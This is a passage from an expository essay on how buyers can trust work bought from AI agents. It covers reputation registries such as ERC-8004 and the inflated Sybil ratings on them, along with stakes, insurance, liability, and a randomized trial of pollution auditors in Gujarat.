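An expert can be corrupt too, but the parties know the expert's name and can sue or refuse to hire that person again. They can't do either to the owner of an anonymous wallet. Any penalty for a model's bad ruling has to fall on the firm that runs it.

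In the dispute over the renewal schedule, a model could find the clause for a few cents, and both sides could then read it themselves. If they still disagreed about its meaning, with $5,000 at stake, it would be worth paying a lawyer to interpret it. Token holders would be a poor choice to judge the dispute, because the firm would have to show a confidential contract to strangers who each earn $5 for reading forty pages.

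All three kinds of judge would struggle with a complaint that the review should have mentioned the exclusivity clause. The planning agent asked only about renewal and cancellation, so the judge would have to decide how much a good reviewer should mention unasked. If the buyer and the operator had agreed in advance that the review must flag any clause with a penalty above $1,000, the judge would only have to check whether the review had done so.

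## Can a reputation carry checked work to the next buyer?

A ruling that a contract review missed the exclusivity clause helps the buyer who complained, but it can help the next buyer only if it stays on the record of the operator that did the work. In the laboratory market, reputation did little to stop fraud, but each buyer knew only about its own dealings. A public record could combine many buyers' experience and include the results of checks that most of them would never pay for alone.

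### A market for lemons in advertised skills

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described a market in which bad used cars ("lemons") drive out good ones. Idle verifiers can drive out careful ones in the same way.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) finds the same structure in the protocols agents use to discover and call one another. An agent can list "summarise indemnification clauses" as a skill, but the listing has no field for how often the agent's summaries are right, so reliable and unreliable agents publish the same advertisement. The unreliable ones need not be lying, since a language model can be wrong about its own abilities.

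Suppose buyers would pay $10 for a contract review they knew to be careful and $4 for one they knew to be hasty. If half of all operators are careful and nobody can tell which, a review sells for $7. A careful review costs $5 to produce and earns the operator $2, while a hasty one costs $1 and earns $6. Careful operators start to rush or leave, and the price drops to $4 as only hasty reviews remain. Yet a careful review is worth $5 more than it costs to produce, and a hasty one only $3 more.

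Mittal proves that free advertising cannot solve this problem, because every operator would copy any wording that earned more trust. The proposed remedy is a "trust layer" on top of the existing protocols. Agents would publish a measured success rate, along with the test used to measure it, the model version and an expiry date. Buyers could send an agent a task whose answer they already know, or rely on a tester that publishes enough detail for others to repeat the test. The network would also store past results. Buyers could then tell good agents from bad ones, provided that faking competence costs an operator more than it gains them.

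In Mittal's simulation, good agents are right 92% of the time and bad ones 55%. Average reliability falls to about 55% when nobody checks the advertisements, and stays near 92% when faking costs 1.5 times what it gains. The simulation used no language models, so it only illustrates the theory.

Tests also measure what an agent can do, which may differ from what its operator will pay for. An operator that passes a test with a careful review can still rush the next job to save $4, unless it expects to lose future business by doing a bad job.

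### How much carelessness a good name deters

Let π be the extra profit per period that an operator earns from its good standing, and δ the weight it gives to money one period later. Future profits from good standing are then worth

π × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = δ / (1 − δ) × π.

In the simplest case, careless work is always wrong, careful work is always right, and an exposed operator loses its standing for good. Care pays when

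e ≤ d × δ / (1 − δ) × π.

With d at 50%, δ at 0.95 and π at $1, good standing deters carelessness that saves up to $9.50.

Contract reviews need a larger premium, because hasty reviews are often right and careful ones are sometimes wrong. If q1 and q2 are again the error rates of careful and careless work, a careful operator's standing is worth

V = π / (1 − δ × (1 − d × q1)),

counting this period's premium, and care pays when

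e ≤ δ × d × (q2 − q1) × V.

If careful reviews have a 2% error rate and hasty ones 20%, a premium of $1 per review deters haste only when it saves no more than $1.44. Deterring haste that saves $4 requires a premium of about $2.78. Even then, a careful operator would lose its standing through honest mistakes after a hundred reviews on average.

Evidence from eBay suggests the price premium for a good name can be smaller than this. In an experiment published in 2006, Paul Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser and two co-authors had an established dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards under its own name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more under the established name, which would be 80 cents on a $10 review. A good name may also bring in more customers, which this comparison leaves out.

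Inflated ratings can reduce the premium further, because a score does little to distinguish sellers when nearly all of them have excellent ones. Resnick and Zeckhauser reported in 2002 that about 99% of buyers' ratings on eBay were positive. At the time, sellers could rate buyers in return, so an unhappy buyer had a reason to stay silent.

### An equilibrium with a price for honesty

Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, work out how large the premium would be in a competitive market. Operators in this market buy answers from a large model, decide how thoroughly to check them, and resell them to users who cannot see the checking. A user who receives a false answer leaves for good. Competition lowers the price only to the point where the threat of losing a customer still makes checking worthwhile. If operators placed no value on future profits, they would not check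 at all.

The main result is that operators check more when more of their users have a lot to lose, as in law or medicine. In the numerical example, a low-stakes user gains 1 from a correct answer and loses 1.5 from a false one, while a high-stakes user gains 3 and loses 10. The cheaper of the two available models is wrong 20% of the time before any checking, and δ is 0.95.

Checking rises with the share of high-stakes users until it reaches a ceiling. The paper puts the error rate at that ceiling below 2%, but its formulas give about 5% for the cheaper model, at a price of 0.87. Of that price, 0.05 pays for the model, 0.49 pays for the checking, and 0.33 is the premium that keeps the operator honest. The ceiling exists because all users buy the same service and low-stakes users gain almost nothing from it at that price, so operators would lose them by charging more for extra checking.

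In the model, users notice every false answer. If they noticed only 30% of them, the premium needed for the same amount of checking would rise from 0.33 to 0.73. The price would then be 1.27, more than low-stakes users would pay.

### When good standing stops deterring

Errors that stay hidden long weaken the incentive even if somebody eventually finds them. Suppose an operator does one review a week and the firm discovers the renewal schedule after two years. The operator loses its standing 104 reviews later. With δ at 0.95, a deterrent of $9.50 shrinks to about 5 cents.

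An operator that plans to quit has no future business to protect on its last job. If buyers know which job is the last, they won't pay a premium for it, so the operator has nothing to protect on the job before that either, and so on back to the first. Sellers rarely announce their departure, but Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found in 2010 that eBay sellers received more complaints than usual shortly before they left.

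Cheap new accounts also weaken the deterrent. If a new account reaches full standing after four jobs, an exposed operator loses four premiums instead of all future ones, and the deterrent falls from $9.50 to $1.76.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows that a better reputation can even increase the temptation to cheat. Buyers entrust more money to an operator with a good reputation, so it has more to steal. For example, an operator might handle $1,000 per period for a 6% fee and be able to steal 70% of the money. If δ is 0.9, its fees are worth $600 in total and theft brings in $700. If a better reputation raises the money it handles to $10,000, the advantage of theft grows from $100 to $1,000, before subtracting the cost of starting again.

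With δ at 0.95, the fees on $1,000 would be worth $1,200, and a better reputation would make the operator more honest. In the simplest version of the model, where reputation changes very slowly and there is no stake, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting when the share the operator can steal exceeds the fee rate divided by 1 − δ. Gatta and colleagues also find that cheating is usually more attractive when an operator that is caught keeps part of its record than when it has to start from nothing.

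Operators may also sell their accounts. The prospect of a sale gives a retiring operator a reason to protect its reputation to the end, but the new owner may want that reputation only to exploit it. At a premium of $1 per job and δ of 0.95, an honest successor would pay at most about $20 for the account. Someone offered $2,000 to pass one false review could outbid that successor.

Even if the account stays with the same operator, the model behind it can change. A hundred good reviews may then describe a model that no longer does the work, while the buyer still sees the same name and score.

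### The three registries of ERC-8004

*ERC-8004* is the main attempt to give agents a record that buyers can read on any marketplace. Its Identity Registry issues each agent a transferable, numbered token that links to a file describing the agent's services. Its Reputation Registry stores scores, each with two free-form labels and an optional link to evidence. Through its Validation Registry, an agent's owner can ask a named validator for an independent check of a job, and the validator posts a verdict that later buyers can look up.

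The rules for ratings became looser during development. An earlier text of the standard, published by Ethereum, limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required buyers to have the agent's signed permission to submit one. Sybil identities could still inflate scores, according to the text. Xiong and colleagues report that the deployed contract has neither restriction. Any account can rate an agent except the agent's registered owner and authorised operators.

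Of the three registries, the Validation Registry matters most for checked work and is the least developed. It had no confirmed deployment on a main network by May 2026, and later announcements do not clearly show one. When 0G Labs (2026) reported in July that the official contracts were live on its blockchain, it named only the identity and reputation registries. In the public discussion of the standard by De Rossi and colleagues, a project called AgentChain says it already runs staked computations with a dispute game that would fit the registry. These computations would give the registry something to record, but they do not show that anyone is using it.

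Buyers would still have to trust the validator even with a working registry. An agent could bribe or collude with a single validator, so the draft extension *ERC-8294* specifies how a network of independent validators could replace that validator.

### What the ratings contain

For now, the public record consists almost entirely of ratings. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026:

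| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Accounts that wrote them | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Typical cost of submitting one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
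| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Many of the registered agents are only placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a description, and 446 bulk transactions had created almost half of the agents. Bulk registration is not always a sign of fraud. A platform called Nookplot appears to have registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate accounts.

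The scores have no common scale. Some run from 0 to 5, others run from 0 to 100, some record yes or no, and 730 on Base are revenue figures. Filtering by label does not solve this. On Ethereum, scores labeled "review" have a median of 4, but a quarter are 86 or higher, because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one.

Reviewers may have done business with an agent without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of digital-dollar transfer that x402 payments use, and these reviewers wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The test was generous because it counted payments to anyone, not only to the agent being reviewed.

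### The price of a better score

The registry's own summary function takes a plain average of whichever ratings the caller selects. If ratings have a maximum of M, the number of false top ratings needed to raise an average from m to a target t is

k = n × (t − m) / (M − t),

rounded up, where n is the number of existing ratings. An agent with 10 ratings that average 80 needs 10 × 10 / 10 = 10 false ratings of 100 to reach 90. They would cost 2.7 cents on Base and 55 cents on Ethereum.

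The deployed contract sets no practical maximum for a rating, so a single rating of 190 would have the same effect. A single rating could also erase a good score. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and one more of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

Even when ratings are capped at 100, most agents have so few that their scores are easy to raise. The median agent rated on a hundred-point scale needed only one more top rating to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of that rating on Base, 0.27 cents, with the 70 cents that the median agent there had received in payments, 259 times as much. The comparison shows that manipulation is cheap, but it overstates the profit, because an agent's past income is not what it would gain from a higher score.

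Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities by tracing the money that reviewers use for transaction fees. Every new account needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay these fees, and somebody has to send it. If the first payments to several reviewers lead back to the same source, on one blockchain or across several, the method treats those reviewers as one group. It doesn't count smart contracts as sources.

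A shared source of funds is only indirect evidence that one party controls the accounts. An exchange, for example, may be the first to fund the accounts of thousands of unrelated customers. Coordination is more plausible in the largest groups, whose members worked through long lists of agents and gave them the same scores and labels. On Base, one reviewer had rated a single agent 1,181 times.

Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the activity may be automated scoring that isn't meant to promote any particular agent. Such scores are also useless to a buyer who wants to know whether anyone has checked the agent's work.

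The standard's designers expected buyers to choose whose ratings to count and other firms to assess the reviewers, so its defenders can reply that it never promised a trustworthy average. Xiong and colleagues found that this layer of assessment did not yet exist. The number of ratings has grown since then, but the range of reviewers has not broadened much. In early December 2026, ASPERN counted 912,753 ratings, of which ten addresses had written 34%. Of the 236,855 rated agents, 92% had been rated by only one address.

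### Ratings tied to payments and checks

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a settled payment or a confirmed task. They would also give each label a fixed scale, replace the average with a median or similar measure, and limit the influence of accounts that share a source of funds.

A median stops one absurd rating from deciding the score, but it does little against many false ratings. For the agent with 10 ratings around 80, 10 or 11 false ratings of 100 would be enough for the median to reach 90.

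An operator can fake proof of payment too, by paying itself from a second account. This is expensive only if somebody else keeps part of each payment. If a marketplace takes 5% of each $10 job, ten false ratings cost $5 instead of a few cents. An operator whose better score earned it an extra $2.78 per review would recover the $5 in two reviews.

A genuine payment shows that a sale took place, but the buyer may still not know whether the review was right. Results of checks are much more informative than buyers' impressions. Suppose a buyer starts out thinking an operator is equally likely to be careful, with 2% of reviews wrong, or hasty, with 20% wrong. After 20 reviews in which a reliable checker found no error, the chance that the operator is hasty falls to 1.7%. If the record contains only buyers' complaints, and only 30% of errors lead to a complaint, 20 reviews without one leave that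 chance at 25%.

The record also has to cover the kind of work the buyer needs, since an agent that summarises meetings well may read contracts badly. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes a separate record for each type of task, based on verified jobs. Marketplaces could then demand stronger checks when an agent takes on unfamiliar work. The drawback is that each record contains fewer jobs.

### Records of resolved forecasts

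Forecasting avoids much of this trouble because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a public contest in which agents estimate the probabilities of events on Polymarket. Agents submit sealed forecasts and reveal them after the deadline. A smart contract scores the forecasts and adds the results to each agent's ERC-8004 record.

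The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. If the market price implies 60%, an agent says 80% and the event happens, the agent scores 0.04 and the market 0.16. The agent's edge is the market's score minus its own, or +0.12. If the event does not happen, the edge is −0.28. The agent's edge therefore averages +0.04 per question if the true probability is 80%, and −0.04 if it is 60%. An agent does best on average by reporting what it believes.

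Separating skill from luck takes a long record. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an 80% chance of detecting an average edge of 0.02 requires about 350 resolved forecasts. An agent has that edge if it is right to differ from the market by about 14 percentage points on every question. Detecting an edge of 0.01 takes about four times as many.

The argument that agents cannot report their records selectively holds for a single account, but an operator can enter many. If an unskilled account has a 5% chance of passing a skill test by luck, an operator with twenty such accounts, each independent of the others, has a 64% chance that at least one passes, and it can advertise that one. The published results come from simulations, so they do not yet show how reliable real agents' records are.

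Few jobs produce outcomes as clear or frequent as these. A contract reviewer could build a similar record on old contracts that courts have already ruled on. But the model might have seen those cases in training, and the operator might take more care over them than over paid work.

### Evidence that expires

Old evidence becomes misleading when the model changes. Mittal would give every test result an expiry date, perhaps thirty days, and cancel earlier evidence as soon as the operator changes the model. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Cairn, a system that continuously reduces the weight of every observation, so an agent has to keep earning its reputation. This decay also helps when the operator does not announce a model change, though it reacts more slowly than Mittal's cancellation rule.

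Expiry makes the record more relevant but shorter. If an operator changes its model every two months and a checker tests one review a week, the record contains at most about eight tests. After eight tests without an error, the chance that the operator is hasty is still 16%, compared with 1.7% after 20. An operator with a long record may also put off a useful upgrade, or hide it, to keep its record.

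Bad records need different treatment, or a dishonest operator could clear its record by changing models. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking an agent's accounts on several blockchains, keeps a record of slashing even after the agent unlinks the slashed account, but counts good ratings only while the link is active. This stops an agent from escaping a slashing by unlinking one account, but its operator can still abandon the whole identity and register a new one.

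*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, model version, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. A marketplace could then discard test results when the model changes but keep any record of fraud by the operator. It would need to know who the operator is, and open registries do not require operators to identify themselves.

### Trust with a spending limit

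A marketplace can also limit how much money a false reputation puts at risk. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a network in which each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to agents it has dealt with. A payment goes through only if chains of unused trust from the buyer to the seller can cover the whole amount.

Suppose two honest agents each trust one member of a fraudulent group for $10. The group can create thousands of accounts that trust one another for $1,000 each, but every payment from an honest buyer must still cross one of the two $10 links. Honest buyers can therefore have no more than $20 at risk at any time. In tests with up to 10,000 fake (Sybil) identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit.

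Each payment reserves the trust it uses until the buyer gives feedback. Good feedback releases the reserved trust, and the buyer also extends new trust to the seller equal to the payment. Neutral feedback only releases the reserved trust, and bad feedback destroys it. New sellers get their first trust from designated honest agents by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the trust they receive, so each new identity costs money.

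Dishonest buyers could abuse bad feedback to destroy trust between honest agents. To do so, they must first spend real money with honest sellers, because only such purchases connect them to the honest part of the network. If chains are limited to four links, an attacker who pays honest sellers $10 can destroy at most $30 of trust among honest agents.

The limit does not stop a patient fraudster, who can do 200 honest reviews at $10 each, earn $2,000 of new trust and then betray it. Hidden errors also help the seller, because a firm pleased with a clear but false summary gives good feedback long before it finds the renewal schedule. Authorising a payment costs about 4 to 21 cents, which is reasonable for a $10 review but equals or exceeds the price of many calls between agents.

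AgentValve also limits only the payment at risk, which is $10 for the contract review, so a false review can still cost the buyer $5,000.

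## Can a guarantee or insurance stand in for a check?

A stake large enough to deter a hasty contract review can be far too small to compensate the buyer for a wrong one. If half of all errors come to light in time, a $34 stake on top of the $10 fee makes careful work more profitable than hasty work. But the firm that signs up for an unwanted third year loses $5,000. Even if it gets the whole stake and its fee back, it recovers less than 1% of the loss.

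A guarantor could instead cover the full $5,000. But if 2% of careful reviews are wrong and each error costs the buyer $5,000, the guarantor would pay out an average of $100 per review, ten times the fee. To reduce the average payout to $1, the error rate would have to fall to one in 5,000 reviews, or the guarantee would have to be capped at $50 per error.

A buyer who turns down the guarantee bears the average loss of $100 itself. A guarantee only moves that loss to the guarantor, who then has a reason to prevent it. A $3 check that catches 80% of errors before the buyer signs would cut the guarantor's average payout from $100 to $20.

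An insurer can also compensate the buyer while the operator bears enough of the loss to deter carelessness. The insurer could pay most of the buyer's $5,000 and leave the operator to refund the fee and pay the first $34, the deductible. The operator would then have the same reason to be careful as it had with the stake. If the insurer paid everything, rushing would save the operator $4 per job and cost it nothing until the insurer noticed and raised the premium.

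### The Agentic Risk Standard

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, set out a common procedure for paying agents and compensating their customers. They call it the Agentic Risk Standard and published it in April 2026. It adds an underwriter, a firm that promises to cover a loss in return for a premium. In their example, a buyer wants an agent to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars:

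1. The buyer and the agent sign an agreement that sets the task, the fee ($2), the test for success and the deadlines.
2. The buyer locks the fee in escrow.
3. The agent asks for the $10. The underwriter approves or rejects the request, and quotes a premium (20 cents) and the collateral that the operator must deposit ($1).
4. Cover begins if the buyer pays the premium and the operator deposits the collateral. Otherwise the job stops, unless a human agrees to bear the whole risk.
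5. The agent receives the $10, makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
6. An evaluator compares the result with the agreement. The operator gets the fee if the work passes, and the buyer gets it back if not. The operator can lose its collateral for a failure that the policy covers.
7. After such a failure, the buyer files a claim, and the underwriter pays the loss up to the policy's limit.

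Steps 3 to 5 and the claim apply only when the agent handles the buyer's money. For reports and slide decks, the standard offers only escrow, on the grounds that the buyer risks only the fee. The contract review is in this group, so the firm would get $10 back and bear the $5,000 loss.

Hua and colleagues tested the underwriting in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. The median job put about $55 of the buyer's money at risk, and 15% of jobs failed on average. The underwriter charged a premium equal to its expected loss after collateral, plus a margin. Buyers bought cover when they expected to lose more than the premium. Operators agreed to post a negligible sum as collateral 90% of the time, but the full amount only 10% of the time.

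When the underwriter estimated every risk correctly and charged no margin, buyers chose cover for 45% of jobs and their average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter lost $1,412. With a 10% margin, it made $3,419. With a 100% margin, buyers chose cover for 13% of jobs and their average loss fell by 24%. An underwriter that estimated that no job carried any risk charged nothing for cover. Buyers wanted cover for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter lost $67,483.

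These figures make the scheme look somewhat better than it is, because buyers' losses leave out the premiums they paid. The underwriter's $1,412 loss was bad luck in this run, since under the simulation's own formulas an underwriter with perfect estimates and no margin breaks even on average, though it would still need reserves to cover such losses.

A larger problem is that the simulation reveals the true outcome of every job. In Lichtenberg's *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (2026), Hua says the buyer's protection is "deterministic, not probabilistic", but this is true only once the evaluator has ruled. A bank receipt can settle whether an agent exchanged $10, but no such receipt exists for a contract summary. Hua and colleagues consider pricing risk the main bottleneck and acknowledge that harm from hallucinations has no agreed monetary measure.

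### What insurers sell and what they exclude

Insurers already cover AI errors, though they sell to companies and not to the buyer of a single review. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from a Washington think tank, describes several of the products. Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance* gives the terms of another, which Armilla AI launched in April 2025 with backing from underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines a technical standard, audits and insurance, according to Fortune (2025). The policies pay out on different events:

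| Insurance | When it pays | What somebody has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | The AI performs worse than an agreed level | Its error rate on cases with known answers |
| Armilla, up to $25 million | The AI underperforms and this leads to damages | That the AI failed, and that the failure caused the loss |
| Testudo | Somebody brings a legal claim over the customer's generative AI | That the claim falls under the policy, after which a court or a settlement fixes the amount |
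| AIUC, up to $50 million | An agent causes harm | That the agent caused it |

Under each trigger, somebody still has to check the work. A performance guarantee may not help the individual buyer, since an operator that promises a 2% error rate can miss one firm's renewal schedule and still keep its promise. Under a litigation trigger, the insurer does not have to decide at the outset whether the review was wrong, but the firm has to discover the mistake and pursue the operator.

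Meanwhile, many insurers are removing AI from their ordinary policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for the American industry, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability insurance. According to the law firm Fenwick, it removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. The loss from a missed renewal clause is purely financial, so it falls outside these categories, and a firm would normally insure it under a professional liability policy.

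W.R. Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer's allegation could be enough to remove an operator's cover. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. But insurers may not use the exclusions they get approved. AIG obtained the option and said it had no current plans to exercise it. Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co said in Insurance News that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication of how widely insurers would adopt the standard forms.

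Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. An operator with such a policy may have to make a claim to find out whether it covers a faulty review.

### Proving a claim

Even under a policy written for AI, whether the insurer pays can depend on evidence that few buyers have. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by the underlying model, because one defect could affect thousands of customers at once. If the reviewing agent's operator had such a policy, the buyer would see the same false sentence whether or not the loss was covered. The insurer would pay if the operator's software cut the last pages off the contract before the model saw them, but not if the model received every page and overlooked the schedule.

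An investigator might need the agent's logs and instructions to tell the two apart, and might have to run the same text through the bare model. Trout and colleagues consider the exclusion unenforceable without such records. Rerunning the computation could not show whether the review was right, but here it can help decide who pays. The investigation would cost too much for a $5,000 claim if specialists had to reconstruct the whole job by hand.

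### Would insurers do the checking?

Unlike most assessors, insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to check it. Trout and colleagues argue that this makes insurers well placed to demand audits, repeat technical tests as models change, and offer lower premiums to safer operators. Trout works for AIUC, which sells this combination of audits, testing and insurance.

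An insurer could test an operator quite cheaply by giving it 100 old contracts with known answers. A careful operator would get about two wrong and a hasty one about 20, so the insurer could almost certainly tell them apart. The insurer would still need to sample paid jobs, since an operator can take more care on a test. If every error led to a claim, full cover would cost the insurer an average of $100 per careful review and $1,000 per hasty one. A premium that reflected this difference would penalize haste far more than a $34 stake would.

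But an insurer pays only for errors that lead to claims, and many errors stay hidden. If 30% of errors lead to a claim, the $3 check before delivery saves the insurer $24 in claims per review. If fewer than about one in 27 do, the check costs more than it saves. Once the buyer has relied on the review, the insurer has a reason not to fund an investigation, because each hidden error it uncovers could cost the insurer $5,000.

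Insurance against cyberattacks is the closest precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that it did little to reduce customers' risk. Insurers had little data on attacks, because companies seldom had to report them. They relied on questionnaires that missed important details of how companies had set up their defences, and a more thorough assessment could drive customers to a less demanding competitor. Premiums depended mostly on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. Lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes kept the details of an incident out of the record, in case they came up in court.

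Trout and colleagues read the record more favourably. They cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses and by 250% across the economy. The insurers' demands may explain the gap, but careful businesses may also be more likely to buy insurance or qualify for it.

Insuring AI agents is also difficult because loss data go out of date whenever operators change models. Insurers can test the current system to estimate its error rate, but those tests don't show how large the losses would be. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating insurable losses from records of what agents do, where customers use them, and how much those customers have at risk.

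When many reviews depend on the same AI model, they can go wrong together, so an insurer that estimates its average losses correctly can still face a much larger loss in a single year. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 reviews a year and pays $5,000 for each one that is wrong. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 2%, it pays about 200 claims a year, or $1 million, and seldom much more. If instead the reviews are perfect in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth a faulty model update makes 20% of them wrong, the average is still $1 million a year, but the bad year costs $10 million. According to Trout and colleagues, three model providers account for over 80% of business deployments, so an insurer cannot easily avoid this risk by signing up more customers.

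Insurance also makes the people it protects less careful. A firm with $5,000 of cover has less reason to read the schedules itself, and an insured operator has less reason to run a second pass. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the usual remedies: deductibles, premiums based on risk, monitoring, and refusal to pay when customers break the policy's conditions. Insurance reduces harm overall only when these remedies prevent more harm than the reduced care causes.

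Trout expects that to happen less often with small risks and with harm to a product's own buyers, because market pressure already gives sellers a reason to be careful. The contract review is a small risk, and the harm would fall on the buyer. But market pressure is weak when buyers cannot see the errors, so an insurer that tested operators could still help.

### Who is liable along a chain of agents

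Firms have less reason to insure against harm they will never have to pay for. The Institute for Law & AI makes this point in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), against the idea that insurance could work without liability. In laboratory markets, liability had the strongest effect of any rule, but the experimenter enforced it.

An AI agent owns nothing and is not a legal person, so a claim has to be made against a firm or person behind the agent. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars to honour a refund policy its chatbot invented. That case involved one company and its own customer. In a longer chain, the reviewing agent might hire a second agent to read the schedules, and that agent might run on a model rented from a third company.

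Tomašev and colleagues would make each operator answer to whoever hired it, but current contracts tend to limit what the model's provider owes. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports similar terms from other providers. If the second agent's operator paid $600 for its model over the year, it can recover at most $600, even if the model caused the whole $5,000 loss. Providers typically don't warrant performance, so the operator may recover nothing. Some providers indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, but that would not help here.

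The loss therefore tends to stay with the smaller firms in the middle or with the buyer. An operator with $600 in total cannot pay a $5,000 claim, and the part it could never pay does not deter it. In theory, liability for the full loss would make haste unprofitable even if only one error in 225 led to a payment. For liability to deter that strongly in practice, the operator would need assets of its own or an insurer that charged it for the risk.

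Legislation has not settled who should pay. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. In the United Kingdom, people harmed by an AI system usually have to prove negligence, according to CSIS, although no settled standard of care exists for AI. Buyers who have a contract with the operator can rely on its terms if they know who the operator is. Buyers who know the operator only as an account on a ledger have nobody to sue and can hope to recover at most the fee and the stake.

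## When have paid checkers been reliable in other trades?

A buyer who has nobody to sue depends heavily on whoever checked the work before delivery. Factories, bond issuers and software projects have relied on outside checkers for decades. Some were accurate, and others told the client what it wanted to hear. They differed in who paid them, who chose them, whether anybody re-checked the work, and whether its actual quality eventually became known.

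### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to file a yearly environmental audit with the state's pollution regulator. An auditor visits in three seasons and measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases. Originally, the factory chose and paid its auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average (then $480), but taking and testing all the samples cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported.

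Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. They randomly divided 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. One group kept the usual system, and the other got four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
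2. The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, averaging 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

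Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated readings at some of the factories under the usual system, without warning the auditors. At those factories, auditors had reported 93% of readings for chimney dust as within the legal limit. The engineers found only 41% within it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, where a factory passes without looking suspiciously clean:

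| Chimney dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the share of readings they reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at factories under the new system. Better auditors therefore do not explain the change.

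About six months after the last audit visits, factories under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those under the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the trial, gives the reduction as 28%. The reduction came mainly from water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories also account for much of the average reduction. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

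The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored them.

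The trial tested the four changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Auditors reported more pollution under the new system even in the first year, before there was an accuracy bonus. Reported pollution then jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus also helped. But the bonus was too small to pay for honest work by itself. Measuring pollution properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than making up the readings, while the best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 more than the worst-paid. Some auditors probably also feared losing their licence or their place in the scheme.

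Gujarat's regulator reformed the statewide system in 2015. According to J-PAL, its software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed price. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial, lists the same two changes as the recommendations the regulator acted on. Without regular re-checks, the statewide scheme may work less well than the trial, because a factory could still bribe its assigned auditor. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues expected the parts of the trial's design to reinforce one another.

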